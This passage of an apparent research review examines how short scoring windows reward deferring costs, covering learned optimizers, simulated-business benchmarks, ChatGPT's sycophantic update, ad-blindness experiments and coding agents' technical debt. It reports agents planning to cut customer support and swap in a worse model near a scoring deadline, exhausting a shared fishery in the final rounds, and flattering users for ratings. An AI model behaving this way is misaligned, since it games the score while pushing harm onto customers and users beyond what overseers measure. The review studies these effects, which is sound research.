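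*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021) offers a remedy that keeps the segments short. The method makes small random changes to the settings and keeps a running total of these changes since the run began. It attributes each segment's loss to that total, so a loss late in the run can count against an early change. In a toy task where short runs favor moving a setting in the wrong direction, a standard method failed with segments of 1 or 10 steps and needed segments of about 100 steps to move it in the right direction. The new method found the correct solution, although it needed 1,000 parallel samples to match an exact calculation.

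An unbiased estimate doesn't help much if training rarely reaches the late steps. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) study learned optimizers, small networks that decide how to update a larger one. They argue that training for these still favours short runs, because every practice run starts from scratch and much of the computing goes into early steps the optimizer already handles well. Their method saves the point where a run reached its lowest loss, before it stalled or got worse, and starts some later runs from there. Starting a robot's episode with the wheel already dry applies the same idea.

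Restarting at difficult points often made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues first trained the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one. After less than seven GPU-hours of training on four small image tasks, their best version beat AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimizer, on every larger task they tried. It also beat Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but lost to Muon on a model with 1.3 billion.

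### Windows that are longer or shorter than they look

The period an evaluator specifies may differ from the period over which training creates incentives. Carlsmith distinguishes between the intuitive episode, a natural unit such as a game of chess or a conversation, and the incentivized episode, the span of time over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, but it may be far shorter. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. By that definition, one transcript contains two episodes if the model receives one reward for doing some work and a separate reward for checking it. Several transcripts that contribute to one reward form a single episode.

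Suppose the repair system works month after month in the same warehouse, and its developers train it on each month's score. With some training methods, a patch made in the first month still goes unpunished when the belt tears in the second. Carlsmith describes an agent that can take a reward of 1 for itself each day or leave 10 for the next day's agent. As he understands it, an agent trained with basic policy-gradient methods learns to take the 1. Training compares the actions available on a given day, and a reward left from the day before raises the total for all of them equally. In the same way, a torn belt lowers the score of every choice in the second month and doesn't penalize the earlier patch. Carlsmith says he is unsure about some of the details.

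Krueger and colleagues built a test of whether a learner that should care only about the present really does. At each step it chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains ½ now and loses 1 at the next step, so an agent that always defects earns −½ per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. With a discount factor of zero, a learner counts only the current step's reward and should therefore defect. A basic policy-gradient learner almost always did.

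The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners often began to cooperate, although the rewards were the same and their own training still gave no weight to future rewards. Larger populations and more frequent selection strengthened the effect.

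An outer loop could lead a learner to cooperate for two reasons. The first is that it covers more time than the inner loop. The second is correlation, which can matter even when selection takes place after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step earlier, so it tends to have a higher reward when selection happens. Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that added up reward produced cooperation only if it covered more than one step. Q-learning without any outer loop settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the rewards that followed it, and because the learner mostly repeats its previous action, those rewards mostly come from defecting twice in a row or cooperating twice in a row.

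An outer loop can therefore make a system more careful about later costs than its nominal window suggests. If the warehouse operator keeps whichever repair system has spent least over a year, the cost of the torn belt affects which system is kept. But a longer effective window also gives a system an incentive to shape its own future circumstances, and its developers may have chosen a short window to avoid that.

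Krueger and colleagues examined this risk in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and users became more or less loyal depending on what they saw. Recommenders trained with an outer loop predicted clicks more accurately, but they also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The simulation had such shifts built in, so the finding is only that the outer loop increased them.

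To shorten the real window again, Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's patience went to another. In the cooperation test, the learners then behaved much like those without an outer loop, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method did not work well in the news simulation. There, the outer loop was associated with larger shifts than ordinary training only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Among weaker ones it was associated with smaller shifts, so a test on weak recommenders alone would have missed the problem.

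## Language-model agents running simulated businesses to a known end date

Simulated businesses meet most of the conditions for deferring costs. A language model runs a company for a set period, its score is a sum of money on the last day, and it can usually save money now in many ways that cost more later. In most of these tests, researchers tell the model what to maximise but do not train it on the result, so the score can influence the model only through its instructions.

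### What counts on the last day

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had models run a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. They scored each run by net worth, which included cash and unsold products, valued at the wholesale price the agent had paid. Under this rule an agent gains nothing by letting its stock run down before the end. But it also loses nothing by buying products it will never sell. In the run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products while it still had some in storage, which Backlund and Petersson call a sign of mismanagement. Among the runs of the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was a different run. A score based on cash alone would therefore have picked another winner. (These runs stopped after 2,000 messages, not on a fixed date.)

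According to the research group Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2's only headline score is the agent's money balance at the end of a simulated year. Stock that cost $100 and is still unsold at that point lowers the score by $100. In the last weeks, an agent therefore scores higher if it stops reordering and sells its remaining stock at almost any price.

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) gave models a larger business to run. The agent starts a subscription-software company with $1 million and no customers. Its score is the cash it holds after 500 days, so having loyal customers at that point adds nothing. Customers pay every 30 days, so one who pays on day 475 will not pay again before the end. Spending to keep that customer happy after day 475 adds almost nothing to the score. Research projects take days or weeks to finish and longer to pay off, so they stop being worthwhile earlier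 than spending on customers does.

SMB Bench values the business more carefully. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, put a model in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. The score is the change in the value of the business:

profit = revenue − cost of goods sold − waste − compensation for short deliveries − operating costs − reserve for lost customers

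Waste includes any closing stock that the business is unlikely to sell before it expires. If short deliveries have led restaurants and caterers to order less, the reserve deducts 28 days of lost orders at 30% of their price. For example, if a restaurant has cut its orders from $100 a day to $50, the reserve is 28 × 50 × 0.3 = $420.

The reserve matters most when the wholesaler runs out of goods a restaurant has ordered. The agent can have the missing goods bought at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price, or deliver too little and pay 5% compensation. The local purchase can lose money on that order, so without the reserve an agent would often do better to deliver too little in the last weeks. Bansal and colleagues write that the reserve and the stock write-down block "quarter-end gaming". These measures remove much of the incentive, but the reserve extends the evaluation window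 by only four weeks. If the restaurant stayed at $50 a day for six months, the loss on the same basis would be about $2,700.

The table compares the four scores when an agent spends $100 in the last days on something that would pay off only after the simulation ends.

| Benchmark | What the agent buys | Effect on the score | What pays in the last weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Stock | None | Nothing special, since stock counts as much as cash |
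| Vending-Bench 2 | Stock | −$100 | Selling off stock and not replacing it |
| CEO-Bench | Customer support | −$100 | Cutting any spending that brings in no cash by day 500 |
| SMB Bench | Stock | None if it should sell in time, up to −$100 if not | Keeping customers supplied and avoiding stock that will spoil |

### How agents ran down a software company

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on CEO-Bench, running each three times. They compared the models with a simple program that kept its prices fixed, concentrated on one customer group and spent steadily on product development and advertising.

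| Agent | Cash on day 500, best run | Bankrupt runs out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | $15,756,408 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $64,459 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $59,625 | 2 |
| GLM 5.2 | $54,327 | 2 |
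| Kimi K2.6 | $43,598 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $38,166 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 |

The other four models, GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, went bankrupt every time. Most agents finished with far less than the $1 million they started with, so a company in poor condition on day 500 is more likely to be the result of bad management than a calculated response to the deadline.

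In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers quickly, then gradually wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. This could be a response to the deadline. An agent that expects further product development not to pay off before the end may cut it and keep collecting payments while customers leave. But a customer who stayed until the end would have paid two or three more times after day 420, so losing all of them 80 days before the end looks premature. Claude Opus 4.8 reached zero customers even earlier, around the middle of its best run. The fixed program never wound down its business and ended with more cash than either. Chen and colleagues describe these as different strategies and do not test what caused them.

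Claude Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week, and its planning fits the deadline more closely. On day 469 it wrote a program to forecast its cash over the remaining weeks. In the program, spending on operations, which covers reliability and customer support, fell from $35,000 a week to $28,000, $28,000, $14,000 and finally $7,000. The company had 7,061 customers at the time, and well over 5,000 would remain at the end under the program's central assumptions. Operations spending would fall by 80% while the number of customers fell by roughly a fifth.

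The same program would temporarily switch the company's product to a cheaper, worse AI model in the third of the five weeks, when only 325 customers were due to pay. Its calculations used a renewal rate of 8% for those customers, compared with 85% in a normal week. By its estimates, the switch would save nearly $140,000 in computing costs and lose about $40,000 in payments. Most other customers would also get the worse product that week, but they would not decide whether to renew until after the better model was back.

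This is a forecast, not a record of what the agent spent, but it shows that a model can plan its spending around when customers pay and when scoring stops. The simulation ended on day 500, so it is unknown whether the plan would have harmed the company after that.

Chen and colleagues did not design their study to test for deferral, but they ran a 50-day version in which every model they evaluated finished with less cash than it started with. An agent that spent very little would probably have kept most of its $1 million, so these agents seem to have made investments that did not pay off in time. In Fable 5's best run of the 500-day version, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before it grew. The 50-day results suggest that the models adapted poorly to an early deadline, but they do not show whether the models pushed costs beyond it, because a company with little cash on day 50 could be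 about to grow or about to fail.

### The last round of a shared fishery

GovSim, a simpler simulation, shows more clearly what happens near the end. Several agents take fish from a shared stock, which holds at most 100 units and roughly doubles between rounds, so the group can take 50 units each round indefinitely. The game normally lasts 12 rounds. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 120 to test a prompting method that tells each agent to work out a division of labour from the shared situation.

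With this method, the agents kept the fishery healthy for almost the whole game and exhausted it in the final rounds. Yuan and colleagues call this optimal, since the end was fixed and known and fish left over had no value. Taking 50 units in each of 119 rounds and 100 in the last gives a total of 6,050, compared with 6,000 for agents that never overfish. The gain is less than 1%, but a real fishery would lose its entire future catch. (Strictly, only the last harvest should take everything, because fish left before then still have time to multiply.)

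Under two other prompting methods, the agents exhausted the fishery earlier. The new method also failed in two similar games. Half the runs had collapsed by round 12 in one game and by round 28 in the other. In those runs, the agents usually divided the sustainable half of the stock each round until, in a single round, they divided all of it. That harvest was a serious mistake, but the same harvest in the last round of the fishery raised the score, so the amount taken does not show on its own whether a harvest was a mistake.

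Other repeated games also show changes near the end, though not for every model. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation between agents collapsed in the last rounds of ten-round games. In an eight-period shared-resource game in *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), Claude agents took 17.7 units more in the final period than their mid-game average, and Llama agents took 9.2 more. These increases shrank to 6.0 and 0.6 units in another version, where a requirement to maintain a reserve still applied in the final period. This suggests that the agents overused the resource partly because they had no further need of it. But the analysis was exploratory, and its standard errors are too small because they ignore similarities between agents in the same group.

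Some models respond to an announced horizon without planning for the last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters contributed more to the group when the game had no fixed end than when it had a fixed length. But when the researchers pointed out the final round of a fixed-length game, the model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings they tried. Smaller models behaved the same whether the end was fixed or not.

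A random ending can also leave a model's behaviour unchanged. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes games that had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of stopping after each round, equivalent to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. At 75%, Gemini models mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 explanations of their moves. An OpenAI model also noted the 75% chance in its reasoning but still cooperated, hoping to build trust for later rounds.

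### When delayed costs do count

SMB Bench tests whether agents can manage delayed costs that affect their score. Each morning the model starts with a blank conversation and its own notebook. It looks up sales records, compares suppliers' prices and places orders. It can also switch on local-market purchases for each customer, an option Bansal and colleagues call shortfall cover.

The benchmark has six businesses, and each appears in three versions that look identical on the first morning. The first is a normal quarter. In the second, customers respond to short deliveries by ordering less, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce orders by two-thirds. In the third, customers respond the same way, and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21.

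Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models over 859 completed runs. Only three models beat a fixed buying rule that ordered enough to cover recent demand plus a small buffer. The table shows average profit per quarter for those three models, the rule and two weaker models.

| Buyer | All quarters | Normal quarters | Quarters with reactive customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
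| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

A more elaborate program based on wholesalers' advice earned $10,795 on average, and one with perfect knowledge of the future earned $16,923. Better decisions could therefore have raised the score.

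Bansal and colleagues then checked 323 quarters with reactive customers, run by nine of the models, to see whether the agent connected falling orders with its own earlier short deliveries. The agent noted the connection in writing in 69 quarters (21.4%). It also switched on cover for all six customers within three mornings of the note in only 12 quarters (3.7%). Grok 4.7 noted the connection in 26 quarters but never acted that quickly. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it did not switch on cover until day 71.

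The 3.7% figure leaves out agents that protected their customers before they saw any damage. By day 14 of the quarters in which only the customers changed, Gemini 4 Argon already had full cover and GPT-6 Astra covered 93.5% of its customers' product orders. A better test of whether agents learned from the damage is to compare the rise in cover in these quarters with the rise in normal ones. None of the nine models showed a clear difference after day 14.

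Agents also often failed to follow their own forecasts. In 136 cases, an agent wrote down how much of a product it expected to sell, and in 107 of them it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Bansal and colleagues found 50 notes in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol called for more stock after a shortage, but the agents increased their orders in only eight of those cases. When the researchers replayed the quarters with the orders the agents had called for, profit rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

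### Training on the last month of a quarter

Bansal and colleagues tried to teach a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to handle delayed costs. In an early attempt with other training methods, they scored individual purchasing decisions for a single product, one morning at a time. The scores rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell because large orders used up storage and cash that the business needed for other products and later mornings. This was partly a horizon effect caused by the short evaluation window, and partly the result of a score that left out other products on the same day.

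The later method scored every run through to the end of the quarter. It started from saved runs by stronger models, restoring the business as it stood on a morning between days 60 and 85. Qwen continued from that point four times, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. Like a robot that starts an episode with a dry wheel, the agent faced the results of earlier decisions without running through the whole delay.

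The researchers tested the trained model on a business that neither they nor the model had used in development. Over 12 quarters, the trained model lost $4,495 on average, while the untrained model with the same instructions lost $5,984. The difference was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133 (95% interval about −$700 to $3,700), so the training may have had no effect on profit.

The training had a clearer effect on behaviour. The trained model switched off customer protection 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, and the number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one. It recognised that empty shelves were hiding demand about as often as before (86% of the time, compared with 85%), so it had apparently become more consistent in acting on this. But protecting customers consistently was expensive because the model still kept too little stock. It spent $11,868 per quarter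 on emergency local purchases, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190.

The trained model also adapted to the end of the quarter. In one notebook it planned to buy nothing on the last day, because deliveries after the close would be worthless. During training, attempts that beat the original run ordered about 100 kg less in the last five days than those that did not. In one example, an agent that bought 3,458 kg in those days lost $808 to the stock write-down, while two attempts that did better lost $34 and $50.

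Some of this is sensible, because fruit and vegetables spoil. But the score values good closing stock at cost, which leaves out the profit from selling it the next morning. A wholesaler that stayed open would want a full delivery on day 90. The closing adjustments charge for lost customers and spoilage but still leave the agent little reason to prepare for the next day.

### Lack of skill or response to incentives

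In both CEO-Bench and SMB Bench, an agent may neglect customers and leave the business worse off, but for different reasons. Lost orders lower the score in SMB Bench, either during the quarter or through the reserve, so an agent that neglects customers there lacks skill, like Berliner's chess program. In CEO-Bench, an agent raises its score by cutting support that could bring in no more cash by day 500, so it is responding to incentives, like the racing agent that doesn't brake at the finish.

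The two explanations predict different results when researchers change the test:

| Change to the test | If the agent lacks skill | If the agent responds to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Use a more capable model | Less neglect throughout | Less neglect early on, and better-timed neglect near the end |
| Move the announced end date | Neglect stays where it was | Neglect moves with the date |
| Charge for damage that appears after the end | Little change | Neglect near the end decreases |

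The weak results on SMB Bench are therefore no evidence that agents respond to deadlines, but they are not reassuring either. An agent that cannot manage delayed costs within the run may also miss chances to exploit costs that fall after it ends, but exploiting a deadline may be easier. An agent only has to know the date to stop spending before the last day, whereas connecting a restaurant's smaller orders with a short delivery weeks earlier requires finding a cause in noisy records. Claude Fable 5's forecast and the final harvests in the fishery suggest that some agents can already exploit a deadline.

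### Running past the announced end

A direct test would separate the end date agents expect from the date the simulation stops. Researchers could give two groups of agents identical companies, telling one group that it will be scored on its cash on day 400 and the other on its cash on day 500. On day 400, without warning, the same fixed program would take over every company and run it until day 500. Any difference between the groups' results after day 400 would then come from the condition in which the agents left their companies.

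Suppose the group expecting the run to end on day 400 has $200,000 more cash than the other group on that day but $300,000 less on day 500. Those agents would have improved their score by moving costs past the announced end. If unskilled management were the only problem, the two groups should leave their companies in similar condition despite their different end dates. A second pair of groups could work under a score that includes a reserve for lost customers. If the reserve removed most of the difference, that would be further evidence that the agents were responding to the score.

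Such an experiment would need many runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one CEO-Bench run and went bankrupt in two others, so three runs per group would show little. Starting each run from the same saved company shortly before the announced end, as Bansal and colleagues did for training, would remove much of this variation. The agents would also have to believe the announced date, so researchers could not repeatedly continue the company past it during training, because the agents would learn to expect this.

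No published study appears to have run a simulated business past its announced end in this way. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) may have the closest design. In it, two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack each other. The researchers tell them that the number of periods is unknown, but the program always stops after ten. This separates what the agents expect from the actual limit but gives them no deadline to exploit. An attack also ends the game immediately, so any later harm from it never appears.

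## Assistants, recommenders and coding agents judged on early results

Chat assistants, online advertising and coding agents continue to have effects after someone measures their results, and in some cases researchers have studied those later effects. A simulated business ends when its score is final, so nobody sees the later consequences of what the agent did.

| Setting | Early result | Possible later cost | How the result affects the system |
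|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | A user's rating of an answer | Dependence, false beliefs, decisions the user regrets | Companies train on it and use it to choose versions |
| Search advertising | Revenue or clicks in a short experiment | Users learn to ignore ads | Engineers use it to choose settings |
| Coding agents | Passing today's tests | Code that is hard to change | Benchmarks and employers judge by it, and developers often train on it too |

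The evidence differs in each setting, and none of it supports all five premises of the incentive argument equally well.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

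Users' ratings influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it. OpenAI already combined several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company then ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users'. The measures included thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

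The A/B test suggested that users liked the new version, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

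This is good evidence that a short-term score can shape a widely used system, but weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal in particular, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI initially thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no comparison with a model that had every change except the thumbs-up signal.

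The update also provides little evidence about delayed harm, because flattery is visible in a single answer and OpenAI recognised the problem within days. A sycophancy test could have caught it before release, without months of waiting for the consequences. OpenAI mentions emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns, but does not report how many users became dependent on the model or made worse decisions.

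### Advice that users later regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs of such harm. They used an automated tool to find conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. In one recurring pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's wording unchanged.

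Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies a reward in training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

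Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that the user had already acted on the advice. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages that the assistant drafted or coached, and many regretted it. One wrote that "it wasn't me", and others reported arguments or rejection. A model trained on ratings given when the assistant drafts the message would be rewarded for the draft and not penalised for any argument that followed.

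The exception was users who had adopted a conspiracy theory and acted on it. They did not give lower ratings, and most still believed the theory. Waiting a month before asking for a rating could therefore help with messages that users come to regret, but not with harm they never recognise. To catch false beliefs, someone would have to check the facts.

These results support the idea that an action can raise the early score and lead to a worse outcome later. They don't show that Claude learned to give such advice because of the ratings. The risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues note that the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

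### Harms that build up over many sessions

For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations. They argue that repeated episodes compound, because a person who acts on a false belief ends up in circumstances shaped by it, but they could not test this with single conversations. In conversations where users handed decisions to the assistant, the risk usually stayed stable, although it increased in a substantial number of cases.

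*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how harm could accumulate even if no single answer is bad. In its example, a user repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, an assistant with memory learns which explanations the user accepts and tailors its reassurance more closely, until the user finds other explanations hard to consider. An evaluator who reads the replies one at a time may find nothing wrong. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) separates harms that appear in one reply, over one conversation and over the long term, partly because users may not notice a slow change in their own views.

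The example is hypothetical, and Li and colleagues warn against treating repeated use as evidence of harm. They cite week-long research in which people felt less lonely just after using AI companions. If heavy users are lonelier, the assistant may have isolated them, or they may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Researchers would need repeated measurements and a suitable comparison group to distinguish these explanations.

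Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise research in which people readily followed an assistant's personal advice but their well-being did not improve. They also cite research in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on the assistant and less inclined to act for the benefit of others. The finding on dependence fits the incentive argument better, because a failure to improve well-being isn't a delayed harm.

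Anderson and colleagues explain why training rarely takes such outcomes into account. A company can cheaply ask which of two answers a person prefers, but to learn whether users regretted a decision, it would have to contact them again weeks later. Even then, it would be hard to tell which answer was responsible. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that developers would train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users could still overrule the assistant's advice.

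### How Google measured ad blindness

The best evidence that a short test can favour the wrong choice comes from advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured "ads blindness", a fall in users' willingness to click on search ads after they have seen poor ones. In a short A/B test, showing more ads could appear to earn more money, because the extra ads bring in clicks at once while users take months to change their habits.

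Suppose a search engine shows 10% more ads, and users gradually become 12% less likely to click on each one. If revenue is proportional to clicks and the habit changes along an exponential curve with a time constant of 60 days, revenue after t days is

1.10 × [1 − 0.12(1 − e^(−t/60))]

times its original level.

| Days since the change | Change in revenue |
|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0% |
| 14 | +7.3% |
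| 30 | +4.8% |
| 90 | −0.3% |
| 365 | −3.2% |

A two-week test would show an average gain of 8.6%, although the change loses money in the long run.

Running the test for longer isn't enough to solve the problem. The immediate effect of extra ads varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine, and Hohnhold and colleagues found that this variation could hide the slower change in users' habits. They couldn't correct for it statistically, so they changed the design of the experiment.

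In one design, both groups go back to seeing the same ads when the test ends, so any remaining difference between the groups must come from what users learned earlier. In the example above, people who had seen extra ads for 90 days would then click about 9% less often than people who had not.

This measurement is available only after the test ends, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a second design to track learning while the test was still running. Each day, they showed the extra ads to users from a fresh random sample of cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser. They compared these users, who normally saw no extra ads, with users who had seen the extra ads throughout. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so the difference between them again measured learning.

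In studies of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level along roughly exponential curves. The studies usually lasted about three months each. Hohnhold and O'Brien's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) attributes the shifts in willingness to the quality of the ads users had seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. Good ads could make users more willing to click.

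Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business.

In this case, researchers measured both the early gain and the later loss by experiment. But engineers used the early result to choose the system's settings, not to train an agent. Engineers who suspect a problem can also run a longer study, which a learning algorithm that receives only the first two weeks of revenue cannot do.

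### Later advertising experiments and feeds

Other companies have since run long tests. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) adapted Google's approach to study how different amounts of advertising affected members' behaviour over time. A long experiment on the music-streaming service Pandora found that listeners were about three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have suggested.

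Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users free of ads since 2013. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms keep such "holdout" groups to measure the combined long-term effect of many short experiments. If a company adopts 20 changes that each look harmless in a two-week test, comparison with a holdout group can still reveal that users have become less active over several years.

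However, more ads do not always drive users away. In one social media experiment, hiding 82% of the ads increased the time people spent on the platform by only 6%. A company with users like these may lose little later by showing more ads now, so the assumption that the later loss exceeds the early gain has to be tested on each platform.

Recommendation systems can use early results more directly, because many of them learn from clicks. Li and colleagues point out that a feed can show someone only acceptable posts and still keep their view of a subject narrow. They also cite research finding that people expressed more moral outrage online after receiving approval for it. That approval came from other users, so the finding shows that feedback can change people over time, but not that a recommender learned to exploit the change. In another study they cite, momentary well-being was higher with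 social media use for some teenagers, lower for others and about the same for the rest. An average over all users could therefore hide harm to one group, even in a long experiment.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

A coding agent can complete a task in a way that makes later tasks harder. Programmers call the accumulated extra work technical debt. Tests that check only whether the program works now do not measure it.

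*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for technical debt in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. In the first month, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. The gain disappeared after two months.

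The changes in quality lasted longer. Warnings from software that checks code for likely problems rose by about 30%, and complexity, which reflects how many different paths a program can take, rose by about 42%. Much of this came from having more code, but projects using Cursor were still about 9% more complex than others of similar size and activity.

Technical debt does not seem to explain most of the slowdown. He et al. estimate that the number of lines added next month varies with complexity raised to the power −0.718, so a 42% rise in complexity cuts output by 22% (1.42^(−0.718) ≈ 0.78). In the same model, using Cursor multiplies output by about 2.8, so most of the gain should have remained. They suspect that many developers tried the tool, became frustrated and used it less. Some of the extra speed lasted where developers kept updating Cursor's settings.

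The projects therefore benefited early and suffered lasting harm, but that harm explains only part of the slowdown. The researchers could see when a project added a Cursor settings file but not how much its developers used the agent, and some comparison projects probably used other AI tools. Nothing in the study trained the agent on a project's speed. Developers could only judge the agent by its early results and decide whether to keep using it.

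### Benchmarks in which agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own earlier design decisions. Its 36 programming problems are divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent receives a new requirement and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation or the requirements still to come. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python code, then has to support two more languages, and later another three. If it writes the first version for Python alone, it can pass the first tests but has to rewrite much of the program later.

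The researchers measured verbosity, the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated, and erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in its most tangled functions. Each function f has a weight of

complexity(f) × √(lines in f)

and erosion is the fraction of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. If three simple functions each weigh 20 and one tangled function weighs 140, erosion is 140/200, or 0.7.

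Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Orlanski and colleagues also measured the histories of 473 human-maintained projects, and erosion rose in 53% of them. Agents' code was about twice as eroded on average, and its erosion grew about five times as fast per stage. The average cost of completing a stage more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem, while the share of stages passing the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%.

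Some of that decline may occur because later requirements are harder. A direct check would be to give an agent the same late requirement twice, once with its own earlier code and once with a clean version that does the same things. The difference in cost and success would measure how much the earlier shortcuts hindered later work. The benchmark instead tracks code quality, which is only a proxy for that effect.

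The agents' instructions did not mention keeping the code easy to extend, so part of the problem could be neglect. When Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code, erosion fell by 34% to 58%. But quality still declined over the stages in most cases, which suggests the models also lacked the skill to keep a growing program tidy. The instruction raised costs and lowered the share of fully correct stages by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about five stages out of 196.

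Newer runs on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard show a similar trade-off. The effort setting controls how much work a model puts into a task.

| Agent and effort setting | Stages fully correct | Cost per stage | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | $0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | $4.17 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | $1.33 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
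| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | $3.87 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Human projects, average | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

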